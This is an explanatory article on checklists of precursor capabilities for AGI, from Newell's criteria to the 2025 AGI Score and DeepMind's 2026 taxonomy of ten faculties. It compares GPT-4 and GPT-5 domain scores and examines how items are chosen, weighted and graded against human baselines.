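# Scoring AI systems against checklists of precursor capabilities for general intelligence

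## What a precursor checklist is, with one scored example

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the breadth of cognitive ability, not just AI that does one thing well. Researchers disagree about how close current systems are to AGI, and much of the disagreement is about what would count. To make the question manageable, some researchers list the abilities they think a generally intelligent system must have, grade an existing system on each, and add up the grades. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-5 a score that readers often report as "57% of the way to AGI".

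The abilities on such a list are called precursor capabilities, and the list is called a precursor checklist. Each line that receives its own grade is an item, and related items form a domain, such as working memory. Scorers can add the domain scores into a single total or report them side by side as a profile.

A checklist names abilities for which scorers must find tests, whereas a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, such as several hundred mathematics problems with an answer key. A benchmark score is the share of those tasks that a system solved, and anyone with the tasks can run them again. Scorers using a checklist may rely on benchmarks, adapted psychological tests or their own judgment after an hour with the model. When systems solve nearly all of a benchmark, or its answers leak into training data, scorers can replace it and keep the list. However, two scorers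 who use different tests for the same list can arrive at different grades.

A checklist total describes one system on the day of testing. Turning it into a forecast, which attaches probabilities to dates, requires an assumption about how fast the missing items will come, and the last points may be far harder to gain than the first.

A checklist total measures partial progress toward general intelligence. In a survey of the field, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2014) thought that testing for general intelligence itself might be fairly straightforward, for instance by asking whether a robot can graduate from a university. He considered measures of partial progress more controversial and problematic.

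### Three meanings of "precursor"

The word "precursor" covers three different claims about an ability, and a total means something different under each.

An ability may be a necessary part of general intelligence, meaning that no system without it would qualify. For example, someone can argue that learning from experience is necessary, and a single generally intelligent system that could not learn from experience would refute the claim. If every item on a checklist is necessary, the lowest grade matters most. A system that fully has nine of ten necessary parts is still not an AGI. Even if we call it "90% of the way" there, we don't know whether the tenth part will take a month of work or thirty years.

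An ability may instead be an early sign, which systems show before they become general. An early sign need not be part of general intelligence. Most infants crawl before they walk, for example, but crawling is not part of walking, and some children skip it. Showing that an ability is an early sign requires many cases in which it appeared first. No one has yet observed a system become generally intelligent, so the most anyone can check is whether the ability appeared before other gains.

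An ability may instead be only a correlate, which means it rises and falls with general ability across some population but isn't needed for it and doesn't come before it. For example, people with large vocabularies tend to do well on tests of abstract reasoning, though nobody uses rare words to solve a pattern puzzle. Such a correlation may not hold outside the population in which it was measured.

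People can easily shift from one meaning to the next, but each step needs its own evidence. A checklist's creators can pick abilities because they correlate in humans, then treat them as necessary parts of AGI by defining a score of 100% as AGI. Readers can then take a rising total as an early sign that AGI is near.

### Early lists

Lists of what a mind must be able to do predate the current interest in AGI and were first used to judge theories. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, offered thirteen criteria for the human mind in *Physical symbol systems* (1980) and a slightly different set in a book ten years later. He complained that psychologists studied the mind one part at a time. A theorist of short-term memory, for example, would fit the results of a particular experiment without asking whether a person with such a memory could function in daily life.

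Between those two versions came a list of ten. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, wanted requirements for a cognitive architecture, meaning the fixed system of mechanisms underneath all thinking. Such a system must:

- behave flexibly, as a function of its environment;
- pursue goals in a rational, adaptive way;
- operate in real time;
- cope with a rich and detailed environment, which takes perception, vast knowledge and control of a complicated body;
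- use symbols and abstractions;
- use language;
- learn from its environment and from experience;
- acquire capabilities through development;
- live autonomously within a social community;
- have self-awareness and a sense of self.

Newell and colleagues said they had no way to know how complete this list was. They also noted that using symbols and using language might turn out to be one requirement, but they kept both because they wanted coverage more than independence. Such an overlap does no harm when the list serves as a reminder, but it counts one ability twice when someone adds up grades.

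In 2003, the psychologist John Anderson and the computer scientist Christian Lebiere, both at Carnegie Mellon University, reduced Newell's criteria to twelve and attached a question to each so that theories could be graded. They called the result the Newell Test. For real-time performance, they asked whether a theory, given its own assumptions about timing, could respond as fast as people do. For language, they asked whether it was ready to take a proficiency test. They found no satisfactory measure for development and evolution, and admitted that the grades there were largely subjective.

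Anderson and Lebiere graded two theories of the mind. Classical connectionism explains thought through networks of simple units whose connections change with learning. ACT-R, their own theory, combines explicit facts and rules with numerical processes that decide which fact or rule is used. ACT-R got its best grade for real-time performance, connectionism got its best for fitting the brain, and both got their worst for evolution.

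Anderson and Lebiere first planned to give letter grades to ACT-R alone. Reviewers persuaded them to add a second theory, and they then thought it improper to grade their own theory against a rival. So they ranked each theory's performance on the twelve criteria against its own performance on the others: one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst". Every theory gets the same set of marks, so the totals would be equal and can't be used to compare theories. The resulting profile was meant to show each theory's supporters where it needed work.

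*Poppering the Newell Test* (2004), a published reply, objected that the test was too positivistic because it stressed the areas a theory should cover, whereas a good test would try to exclude false predictions. It granted that Newell's list could be the basis for a stricter test. The objection applies only partly to AI systems, since they are not theories, but a list of areas to cover does reward systems for showing some ability in every area, and it can hide how a system fails within an area.

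The step from theories to machines came out of a workshop at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, in October 2009, where researchers tried to draw up a common roadmap to AGI. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) presents the result. It adopts, with small changes, a set of requirements that John Laird, Newell's co-author in 1989, later drew up with a colleague. It adds fourteen competency areas, each with several subareas, ranging from perception, memory, attention and reasoning to emotion, motivation, social interaction and the building of physical objects.

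To grade a system, Adams and colleagues would place it in a scenario and give it tasks there. In one of their seven scenarios, a robot had to find the kitchen in an ordinary house it had never seen and make coffee the way the householder liked it. Others were set in a preschool, a high-school class and a stream of unfamiliar video games. The tasks in each scenario together had to cover all fourteen areas, so that choosing a convenient environment would not narrow the list. But they saw a weakness in any long list of tasks. A developer could write a separate narrow program for each task and a switch to choose among them, and the combined system would pass without being general in any interesting sense.

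Adams and colleagues wrote that if a system did well on tasks covering 25% of the areas, in several scenarios, its makers could reasonably claim interesting progress. At 50% the progress would be very substantial, and at 90% the makers could say they were almost there. Adams and colleagues called this a qualitative assessment and denied that the roadmap gave a rigorous, objective percentage of progress. They also wrote that their list was most likely neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI. On that view, the fourteen areas are a guide for thinking up tests, and a system might reach general intelligence without some of them or have all of them and still fall short.

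### CHC theory

Hendrycks and his co-authors published the AGI Score in October 2025. Its items come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which draws on psychological research to sort human cognitive abilities into a hierarchy. The makers of earlier lists relied mostly on their own informed judgment.

Psychologists build the hierarchy by giving many different tests to a large number of people and calculating how closely the scores on each pair of tests are correlated. People who are good at repeating digits backward, for example, tend to be good at other tasks that require holding things in mind, but the link with musical judgment is weaker. A statistical method called factor analysis then reduces these correlations to a small number of underlying dimensions. Psychologists group together the tests that depend heavily on the same dimension and give that dimension a name.

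Narrow abilities, such as induction, associative memory and visual scanning, are at the bottom of the hierarchy. Broad abilities are one level up, and each covers several narrow ones. The broad abilities also correlate with one another, and a single general factor at the top accounts for much of that correlation. Charles Spearman proposed such a factor in 1904. Adams and colleagues recount that later psychologists doubted that a single capacity could fully describe intelligence, because a person may be much stronger in one domain than in another, and two people with equal overall scores may be good at different things. A hierarchy can represent these differences as well as the general factor.

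Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. They cite over a century of factor analyses and note that almost all the major intelligence tests clinicians give to individuals moved toward CHC designs when they were revised in the late 1990s and 2000s. Kevin McGrew, whose papers are among their main references for the theory, is one of the 33 co-authors. They refer readers to other literature for the theory's limitations.

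Two of those limitations matter for a checklist. First, the theory is based on correlations among people, so it describes how people differ. An ability that every test-taker has to the same degree produces no correlation and doesn't appear in the hierarchy, even if a mind needs it. Second, the groupings describe human minds. In people, broad knowledge and skill at solving new problems go together to a fair degree, but in the scores below, GPT-4 has 80% of the points for general knowledge and none for reasoning. This gap gives scorers good reason to test each ability separately, and a reason to doubt that the human groupings are the natural ones for a machine.

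### The AGI Score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that does at least as well as a well-educated adult in both "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning breadth and depth. Their standard is an individual, so a system need not match the combined expertise of all educated people. Their AGI Score runs from 0 to 100%, with 100% meaning AGI. This definition makes every item necessary, since a system that lacks any one of them scores below 100%, and makes the items together sufficient. Both claims are stronger than any made for the 1989 and 2012 lists, and correlations among people cannot establish either.

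The score has ten domains, which derive from the broad abilities of CHC theory, and each is worth 10% of the total. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted them equally to favor breadth, a decision to which critics object. Google DeepMind has a different list of ten faculties. Each of the score's domains is divided into two to ten items, which have their own shares. Reasoning, for example, has five: deduction (2 points), induction (4 points), theory of mind, or working out what someone else knows or believes (2 points), planning (1 point) and adaptation (1 point).

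GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 points, or 70%, in the reasoning domain. It received full points for deduction, theory of mind and planning. A sample planning task is to fit a two-week trip to three cities around limited flight connections and a meeting with a friend. GPT-5 received half the points for induction and none for adaptation. The sample test for adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker has to discover an unstated sorting rule from being told only "right" or "wrong".

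The table gives both models' scores as percentages of each domain. The second column gives the points each item contributes to its domain's total of 10.

| Domain | Items and their points | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 60% | 100% |
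| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, vision 4, cross-modal 2 | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, meaning 3, verbatim 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding hallucination 4 | 40% | 40% |
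| Visual processing | Perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | Phonetics 1, speech recognition 4, voice 3, rhythm 1, musical judgment 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | Ten simple timed tasks, such as reading, copying, reacting and moving a pointer | 30% | 30% |
| **Total (AGI Score)** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The ten domains count equally, so the total is their average. Two of the domains cover memory. Storage is the ability to take in something new and keep it. In one sample question, the system must summarize the ending of a novel draft that the user showed it the day before. Retrieval is access to what the system already knows. Both models scored 4 of 6 retrieval points for producing ideas and words fluently, and both lost all 4 points for hallucination, which is confidently stating false things. One sample question for hallucination is about Napoleon's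 key strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place.

GPT-5 (2025) scores 30 points higher than GPT-4 (2023). The domain scores give little reason to expect the same pace to continue, which would close the remaining 43 points in about three and a half years. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed account for 23 of the missing points, and none of the three improved between the two models. Reading and mathematics supplied 10 of the 30 points gained, but both are now at their maximum. Another 10 came from vision and hearing. Hendrycks and colleagues record that GPT-4 could not take in images or sound at all, and the gain from first adding those abilities cannot be repeated.

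The table is also the strongest argument for a checklist. Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted to test basic abilities separately because a system can often complete a complex task by working around an ability it lacks. A model with no lasting memory may still answer questions about a long project if someone pastes the whole file into its input each time, so a benchmark built from such questions would not expose the gap. The gap is visible in the profile, which shows a zero for storage next to full marks for mathematics, but not in the average of 57%.

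Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical abilities such as motor skill and touch from the score because they want to measure a mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. A model without a body could therefore get a perfect AGI Score and still be unable to make coffee. Hendrycks and colleagues also exclude specialized know-how with economic value, and they say the score does not directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy. Adams and his co-authors had made the opposite choice on both points. Their competency areas include touch, tool use and navigation, and they adopted the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson's proposed goal for human-level AI, which is that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay.

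The AGI Score specifies a large collection of tasks rather than a fixed dataset. Anyone can give these tasks to a model by hand and add the best tests available at the time. This keeps the score from becoming outdated as a fixed benchmark does, but it also makes a grade depend on who gave it and when. The grades for GPT-5 describe the model in its "Auto" mode.

All of these scores date from 2025. On August 19, 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website listed totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5 but for no later model. The 57% therefore measures one model from 2025 and cannot be used as a score for the AI systems of late 2026.

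## Choosing which capabilities go on the list

A checklist can only measure the abilities its makers thought to include. Two groups of researchers published lists of ten abilities within six months of each other, and they disagree about several of the ten. The AGI Score (October 2025) gives a tenth of its points to speed and has no entry for metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking. Google DeepMind's list (March 2026) includes metacognition but not speed.

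### Where the abilities come from

Hendrycks and colleagues drew on psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities with tests. They reason that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, so a list should start with what human minds can do. Psychometrics also has tests designed to isolate one ability at a time. Psychologists developed the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of cognitive abilities before anyone wanted to grade language models with it, so nobody could have shaped it to favor a particular model.

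That independence covers only the theory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, distinguishes the theory's origin from later decisions about how to adapt human tests to machines, weight the results and certify a system as an AGI. Those decisions were up to the checklist's makers, and the paper argues that the makers need to disclose them.

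Anyone building a list from the theory must also choose which parts to use. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which offers a framework for interpreting what AI systems do, also starts from CHC theory but keeps only five domains. It counts smell, touch and bodily movement among the theory's abilities, and none of these has a domain in the AGI Score. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) also keeps five domains. One of them is sensory and motor ability, and the paper concludes that a system without it lacks the full human range. CHC theory can therefore support a list of five or ten domains, with or without abilities such as touch and movement.

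The AGI Score also goes beyond CHC theory. Hendrycks and colleagues note a matching CHC ability beside most of their items, but they name no matching narrow ability for theory of mind, planning, adaptation, hallucination or the quality of a synthetic voice, which together account for 11 of the 100 points. They seem to have chosen those items by their own judgment, as the makers of older lists did.

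DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) draws more widely on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients. These methods can reveal abilities that CHC theory misses because everyone has them. For example, some people with amnesia can learn a new skill through practice even though they struggle to remember new facts. This suggests that learning skills and learning facts are separate abilities, and DeepMind's list separates them.

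No single method determines how many abilities there are or where one ends and another begins. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that many debates about human cognition remain unsettled. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, the blog post that announced the list, Burnell and Kelly (2026) say they "hypothesize" that the listed abilities will be important.

A list that starts from theory can also include abilities that nobody yet knows how to test well. Burnell and Kelly say good tests are scarcest for five entries: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for designing tests of these abilities. A list that starts from existing test batteries avoids this problem, but it may leave out abilities the batteries don't cover.

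A third approach is to list feats that anyone can check, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen or graduating from a university, rather than abilities drawn from psychology. Alan Thompson, who publishes a running countdown to AGI, also requires a physical body. The AGI Score has a few items of this kind. In one, a system must watch a film of up to three hours and answer simple questions about it, such as who took credit for a piece of magic in *Wicked*.

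Judging feats such as making coffee requires no theory of the mind, so people who disagree about intelligence can still agree on whether a system succeeded. But a failed feat doesn't show what went wrong. A robot that fails to make coffee may have poor vision, a clumsy grip or no plan. There is also no principle for deciding when a list of feats is long enough. Burnell and colleagues treat tests of complete real-world tasks as a complement to tests of separate abilities. Tests of separate abilities can help explain why a system fails, while tests of complete tasks are better for deciding whether to deploy it. On that view, feats are more useful for checking a list of abilities than for choosing what goes on it.

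### The two lists compared

DeepMind's list is a taxonomy of ten "faculties", each of which contains several narrower abilities. Eight faculties are basic:

- perception, or taking in information from the senses;
- generation, or producing text, speech and actions;
- attention, or focusing on what matters;
- learning, or acquiring new knowledge and skills;
- memory, or storing and retrieving information over time;
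- reasoning, or drawing valid conclusions;
- metacognition;
- executive functions, such as planning and holding back a habitual response.

The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, are composite because each requires several basic ones at once. Burnell and colleagues hypothesize that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten would probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. This claim is weaker than the AGI Score's, under which a system must satisfy every item to be an AGI.

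The table shows where each list puts the same ability.

| Ability | AGI Score | DeepMind's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | A domain | Part of memory |
| Reading and writing | A domain | Split between perception and generation |
| Mathematics | A domain | Split between reasoning and problem solving |
| Reasoning | A domain | A faculty, with novel problems under problem solving |
| Planning | 1 point in reasoning | Part of executive functions |
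| Adapting to changed rules | 1 point in reasoning | Part of executive functions |
| Working memory | A domain | Part of executive functions |
| Long-term memory | Two domains, storage and retrieval | Part of memory, with no fixed split between short and long term |
| Learning | Mostly in memory storage | A faculty |
| Vision | A domain | Part of perception |
| Hearing | A domain | Part of perception |
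| Speaking | 3 points in auditory processing | Part of generation |
| Making images and videos | 3 points in visual processing | No entry |
| Speed | A domain | Outside the faculties, but measured across all of them |
| Attention | No item of its own | A faculty |
| Metacognition | No item of its own; hallucination comes closest | A faculty |
| Social cognition | Scattered over knowledge, vision and reasoning | A composite faculty |
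| Controlling a body | Left out, apart from moving a virtual mouse | Part of generation |

The AGI Score's speed domain combines CHC theory's broad abilities for processing speed and reaction speed. For each of its ten tasks, Hendrycks and colleagues compare the system's speed with that of an average well-educated adult, including any time the system spends "thinking". Burnell and colleagues agree that speed is partly cognitive, since a good strategy leads to an answer sooner. They leave speed off their list of faculties because it also depends on hardware and network connections.

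DeepMind has the better argument on speed. Moving a model to faster chips could raise its AGI Score without changing which problems it can solve. Ignoring speed would also be a mistake, since a self-driving car has to recognize a hazard in time to react. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed alongside every faculty instead of treating it as a separate one.

The AGI Score describes both on-the-spot reasoning and working memory in terms of attention, but it has no separate item for ignoring distractions or noticing a sudden change. Distraction may well deserve its own test. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) discusses an experiment by other researchers, who added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In the median comparison, the average score moved by less than one percentage point, but scores on individual questions moved by almost seven points on average.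 The gains and losses nearly canceled out, so an ordinary reasoning score would hide the effect. However, some of that movement may be random variation between attempts.

The AGI Score's closest item to metacognition is hallucination, worth 4 points. To pass, a system must give false answers to fewer than 5% of a set of short factual questions. A system that declined to answer almost everything could meet that standard even if it were poor at judging what it knows. DeepMind's version of metacognition includes judging how likely an answer is to be right, noticing one's own errors and changing strategy in response. Hendrycks and colleagues don't explain why they left these abilities out, but it's probably because their domains follow CHC theory's broad abilities, which don't include metacognition.

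They do explain their treatment of social skills, which they say the other domains already cover. They count empathy as part of common sense, reading facial expressions as part of describing images, and working out what someone else believes as part of reasoning. A system with poor social skills would therefore lose a few points in three places, and its profile would not show that the losses had a common cause. DeepMind makes social cognition a separate faculty because social situations require many abilities to work together. Its definition includes cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception, and Burnell and colleagues note that people could consider the last two harmful. A higher grade on those two would be progress toward human-level ability, but not necessarily desirable.

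Neither list is limited to what human minds do. Hendrycks and colleagues give 3 points for generating images and short videos, although they recognize that people usually need tools for anything complicated. They argue that turning abstract concepts into new visual information is critical to general intelligence in the modern era. Burnell and colleagues cite built-in image generation as an ability humans lack and have no entry for it, but they include control of a body or a robot, which the AGI Score excludes.

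### Deciding whether an ability belongs

Both lists look reasonable, so a reader needs a way to judge individual items. Four questions help, especially when scorers plan to add up the grades.

One way to test whether an ability is necessary for general intelligence, or merely usual in humans, is to look for clearly intelligent people who lack it. People who have been deaf from birth would lose most of the AGI Score's 10 points for auditory processing, and a well-educated adult who speaks only Japanese would lose all 3 points for English usage. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and suggest adapting them to other languages. An item that fails this test may still be useful for describing a system, but it can't be a condition of general intelligence.

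A substitute for an ability counts against listing that ability only if it works everywhere people use the ability. For example, developers often connect a model to a search tool because its own recall of facts is unreliable. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". The search tool can look up the date of a battle, but it can't find out what a colleague said in a private conversation yesterday.

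**Does it overlap with another item?** When items overlap, a total score counts the same ability more than once. Some overlap is unavoidable, since following a film takes vision, hearing and working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues gave visual working memory more points than textual working memory partly because their reading items already test how well a system keeps text in mind. DeepMind's taxonomy also has overlaps, such as mathematics, which appears under both reasoning and problem solving, but they do less harm because DeepMind proposes a profile rather than a total.

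**Can a system fail a capability's test because of the input format alone?** Language models receive text in chunks called tokens, which are often whole words. A model can therefore miscount the r's in "strawberry" even though it can explain what a strawberry is. This failure has more to do with how the model receives text than with its ability to count.

One remedy is to give the same task in more than one format. The AGI Score does this for induction, using Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker must find the pattern in a grid of shapes. Scorers present the puzzles once in pictures and once in words, with 2 points for each format. GPT-5 scored 2 of the 4 points, but the published score isn't broken down by format, so it could mean full marks in one and none in the other, or middling results in both.

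The formats a model can handle strongly affect its total AGI Score. A text-only model cannot earn about 30 of the points: 20 for visual and auditory processing, 8 of the 10 for working memory, and 2 for the picture version of induction.

### Three items put to the test

Pointer fluency, worth 1 point, is how quickly and accurately a system moves a mouse. In the sample tasks, the system draws as many circles as it can in 30 seconds, sketches a tyrannosaur and closes browser tabs one at a time by clicking each X. The item corresponds to "movement time" in CHC theory. Hendrycks and colleagues allow a virtual mouse because they don't assume an AGI needs a body.

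This item does badly on all four questions. A paralyzed person can be brilliant without ever moving a mouse. A system could close the same tabs with a keyboard shortcut or a line of code, and the item excludes those methods only because it requires a click on the X. The tasks overlap with vision, because the system has to find the button, and with another item that asks for quick sketches. A model without mouse controls scores zero regardless of its other abilities.

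Operating ordinary software is a related ability that is still useful. DeepMind's taxonomy includes it as "computer control" and doesn't require speed. That version is easier to defend because so much office work takes place in software designed for people.

Long-term memory storage, worth 10 points, is a much stronger candidate. In the AGI Score's tests, a system might learn the jobs and hobbies of several fictional people, read a 3,000-word story or be taught a procedure for cleaning data. The scorers then question it in a new session, typically after 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences, with external tools such as internet search turned off.

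The case for requiring a system to retain what it learns goes back to the early use of the term AGI. Burnell and colleagues quote a definition, from a book Goertzel co-edited, that requires a system to learn to solve problems it didn't know about when it was created. Retaining what it learns is a large part of that. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that can't retain anything new between sessions can be called generally intelligent. He criticizes the AGI Score as a "flat checklist" on which such a system can make up the lost points on other capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed the score, compare this inability to retain new information to amnesia.

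It is harder to say whether something else can substitute for storage. Developers already make up for its absence with very long inputs or a searchable database. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that long inputs are expensive to process, can overload the model's attention and don't scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. They also say that looking up facts in a database cannot replace a memory that changes with experience.

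These objections apply to particular workarounds, and better engineering could overcome them. If a system kept good notes and remembered everything its user told it for a year, it could reasonably be said to have long-term memory, even if the notes were in a separate file. Burnell and colleagues partly take this view, since they are neutral about how memory works and prefer to evaluate a whole system, including its built-in tools. But even a successful workaround wouldn't show that a system can do without memory, because the notes would be another form of it.

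Storage does fairly well on overlap and format. Testing it after a wait and in a new session separates it from working memory. It is harder to separate from learning, since a system can't remember what it never learned. Burnell and colleagues list learning and memory as two faculties but acknowledge that testing them separately may be difficult. Some of the AGI Score's tests use faces, voices or films, which a text-only system can't process. Others use stories and phone numbers, so scorers can test storage in text alone.

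Theory of mind, worth 2 points, gives mixed results. In the AGI Score's sample question, Mary picks up a can of potato chips in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The chips are moldy, and the system has to say whether Mary is likely to know that. To earn the points, a system has to match human accuracy on two benchmarks of questions about what people know, believe and intend.

Whether a system needs theory of mind depends on what the system is for. A machine could prove theorems without considering what anyone else believes, but it would struggle to teach, negotiate or notice that a customer had misunderstood. If AGI means matching people across the range of cognitive abilities, those activities count, so theory of mind belongs on the list. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with poor social understanding to do badly in complex interactions, though they say researchers still need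 to test how each faculty affects real-world performance.

Substitution and overlap between capabilities are more troublesome. A system can answer the question about Mary by reasoning from the fact that cans are opaque. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that such questions require both reasoning and general knowledge. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the system has a separate social ability, and a wrong answer may be due only to poor reasoning or missing knowledge.

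The format may also make the task too easy. In the sample question, the system is told about the mold and then asked what Mary knows. In a real conversation, nobody points out which belief matters. GPT-5's full points for theory of mind therefore support only a narrow claim about answering written questions. A list should probably keep theory of mind, place it under social cognition as DeepMind does, and test it in live conversation as well as with written questions.

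### Human abilities as a template for machines

Pointer fluency illustrates a broader objection to both lists, which is that abilities that matter in people may not matter in machines. A list based on human abilities can penalize a machine for lacking something it doesn't need, and it can miss abilities that only machines have.

The sharpest recent critique, *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025), argues that CHC theory and language models are incompatible and calls the comparison between human and artificial intelligence "meaningless". That goes too far, because even if a model's abilities don't divide up as a person's do, asking whether it can remember yesterday's conversation is still meaningful, and the answer matters to anyone who wants to use the model.

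More careful critics accept human tests but question what the scores mean. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that standardizing a test makes the procedure repeatable but doesn't establish that it measures the same thing in a machine as in a person. To repeat digits backward, for example, a person has to hold them in mind, whereas a language model still has them in its input while it answers, so the same score may reflect quite different abilities.

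Reynolds reports some evidence that this matters in practice. Researchers ranked language models by their scores on psychological tests designed for people, then by their behavior on related tasks. The rankings disagreed, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. This result is a reason for caution about the AGI Score's tests, but it doesn't refute them, because measures of attitudes differ from puzzles with right answers.

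Reynolds still considers CHC theory a legitimate way to make sure that a set of tests includes varied tasks, not just one familiar kind. That use doesn't require machines to share the structure of human abilities. The theory becomes more doubtful when someone treats its categories as the real components of a machine's mind. Whether AI test results correlate as human ones do is a separate question, relevant to how much weight each capability gets in the score.

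Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind anticipated much of the objection. They think it likely that some aspects of human cognition are irrelevant to machines and that machines will develop abilities the taxonomy doesn't cover. Some AI systems, for example, can already perceive their surroundings with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. The researchers describe the taxonomy as a starting point and expect to revise it.

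Burnell and colleagues also say that the taxonomy concerns what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. For example, people read by sight or touch, while language models receive text directly as tokens. In their view, an AGI must understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page, but it doesn't have to read the way people do.

This reply works well for abilities that have a visible result, such as reading and memory, but less well for others on DeepMind's list. Burnell and colleagues say attention is critical when a system has limited resources and a complex environment, so a machine with far more resources might need less of it. They also list "thought generation", the production of internal thoughts, and concede that it may be impossible to evaluate. That item is about how a system reaches an answer, which the taxonomy was supposed to leave open.

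The objection is also weaker when the question is whether a machine can match people, since human abilities are then the right standard by definition. It is stronger when people use the score to judge how powerful or dangerous a machine is, because a system with poor rhythm and no long-term memory could still outperform every human expert in some important field.

Reynolds points out that success in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning could come from general ability or have a narrower explanation. For example, the system may depend on familiar interfaces, short tasks or questions that resemble its training data. These explanations predict the same results on the existing list, and adding more abilities may not help distinguish them if the kinds of tests stay the same. Evaluators would have to change the conditions, for example by giving the system an unfamiliar tool or a task that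 takes several days.

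## Scoring each item

To grade a system on an ability such as memory, an evaluator first has to decide what the system must do, how well, and with what help. Different decisions can raise or lower the same system's score by several points.

### Tasks and pass marks

For many items in the AGI Score, Hendrycks and colleagues describe an ability, give sample questions and name one or more existing benchmarks with a pass mark. One sample question for common sense is whether making a sandwich usually takes longer than baking a loaf of bread. To earn the 2 points for common sense, a system must score above 85% on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations, and above 80% on a set about commonsense morality.

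A benchmark covers only some of the possible questions about an ability, so Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat passing it as necessary but not sufficient. A system that passes can still lose the points by failing other questions of the same kind. For other items, the benchmark alone is enough. A system that scores above 95% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, earns both points for arithmetic unless further checks suggest that it memorized the answers or fails when the questions are changed slightly.

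Some items have no benchmark. To earn 2 points for natural speech, for example, a system must sound natural rather than robotic to a grader.

The pass marks also vary in strictness. In science, a system earns one point for each top grade on the Advanced Placement exams in physics, chemistry and biology, which American high-school students take for college credit. The maximum is 2 points, so a system that knows no chemistry can still get full marks. Visual reasoning is much stricter. A system needs more than 80% on each of five benchmarks, which cover skills such as reading clocks, interpreting charts and mentally folding shapes.

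### Which people to compare with

A pass mark of 80% could be easy or very hard, depending on how people do on the same questions. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by comparison with a well-educated adult, but they use several standards to set pass marks, rather than always using that adult's typical score.

| Item | Pass mark for full points | Human standard |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, each of ten tasks | At least as fast as the comparison group | Average well-educated adult |
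| Fluency, each of six kinds | At least as good as the comparison group | Typical well-educated adult |
| Science | Top exam grade in two subjects | Roughly the top fifth of exam-takers |
| Induction | 90th percentile on Raven's matrices | A general human population |
| Speech recognition | Fewer than 5.83% of words wrong in clean audio and 12.69% in noisy audio | Human error rates |
| Visual reasoning | Above 80% on five benchmarks | None given |

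On the induction item, a person at the 50th percentile would earn 2 of the 4 points, the same as GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every dimension they test, not just someone with a college degree. Many well-educated adults would probably score below 100%, so GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't show how far it is from a typical graduate. Measuring that would require giving graduates the same tests.

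Burnell and colleagues, the Google DeepMind researchers who drew up the list of ten faculties, criticize existing efforts, including the AGI Score, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. They propose giving a large sample of people the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. The people would be adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma, and the sample would otherwise reflect the population's demographics.

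They chose this group as a compromise. They want to capture the full range of human ability, but many real-world situations call for knowledge that people usually develop by adulthood and through formal schooling. A different group would change the results. The same answers on a reasoning test might score higher than 60% of high-school graduates but only 40% of university graduates.

### Partial credit

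Partial credit can measure an ability more accurately than a single pass mark. For speech recognition, a system gets 2 points if it transcribes clean audio as well as people do, and another 2 if it can also manage noisy audio. A score of 2 therefore means that the system matches people on clean audio but can't manage noisy audio.

The perception score is harder to interpret. Perception has five tasks, such as captioning images and spotting physically impossible events in a video. A system gets 2 points for being proficient at one task and 4 for being proficient at all five, with no score in between, so GPT-5's 2 points could mean that it was proficient at anywhere from one to four tasks. GPT-5 may have failed badly or come close on visual reasoning, where it scored zero, because Hendrycks and colleagues give no credit unless a system is proficient at every skill in that item.

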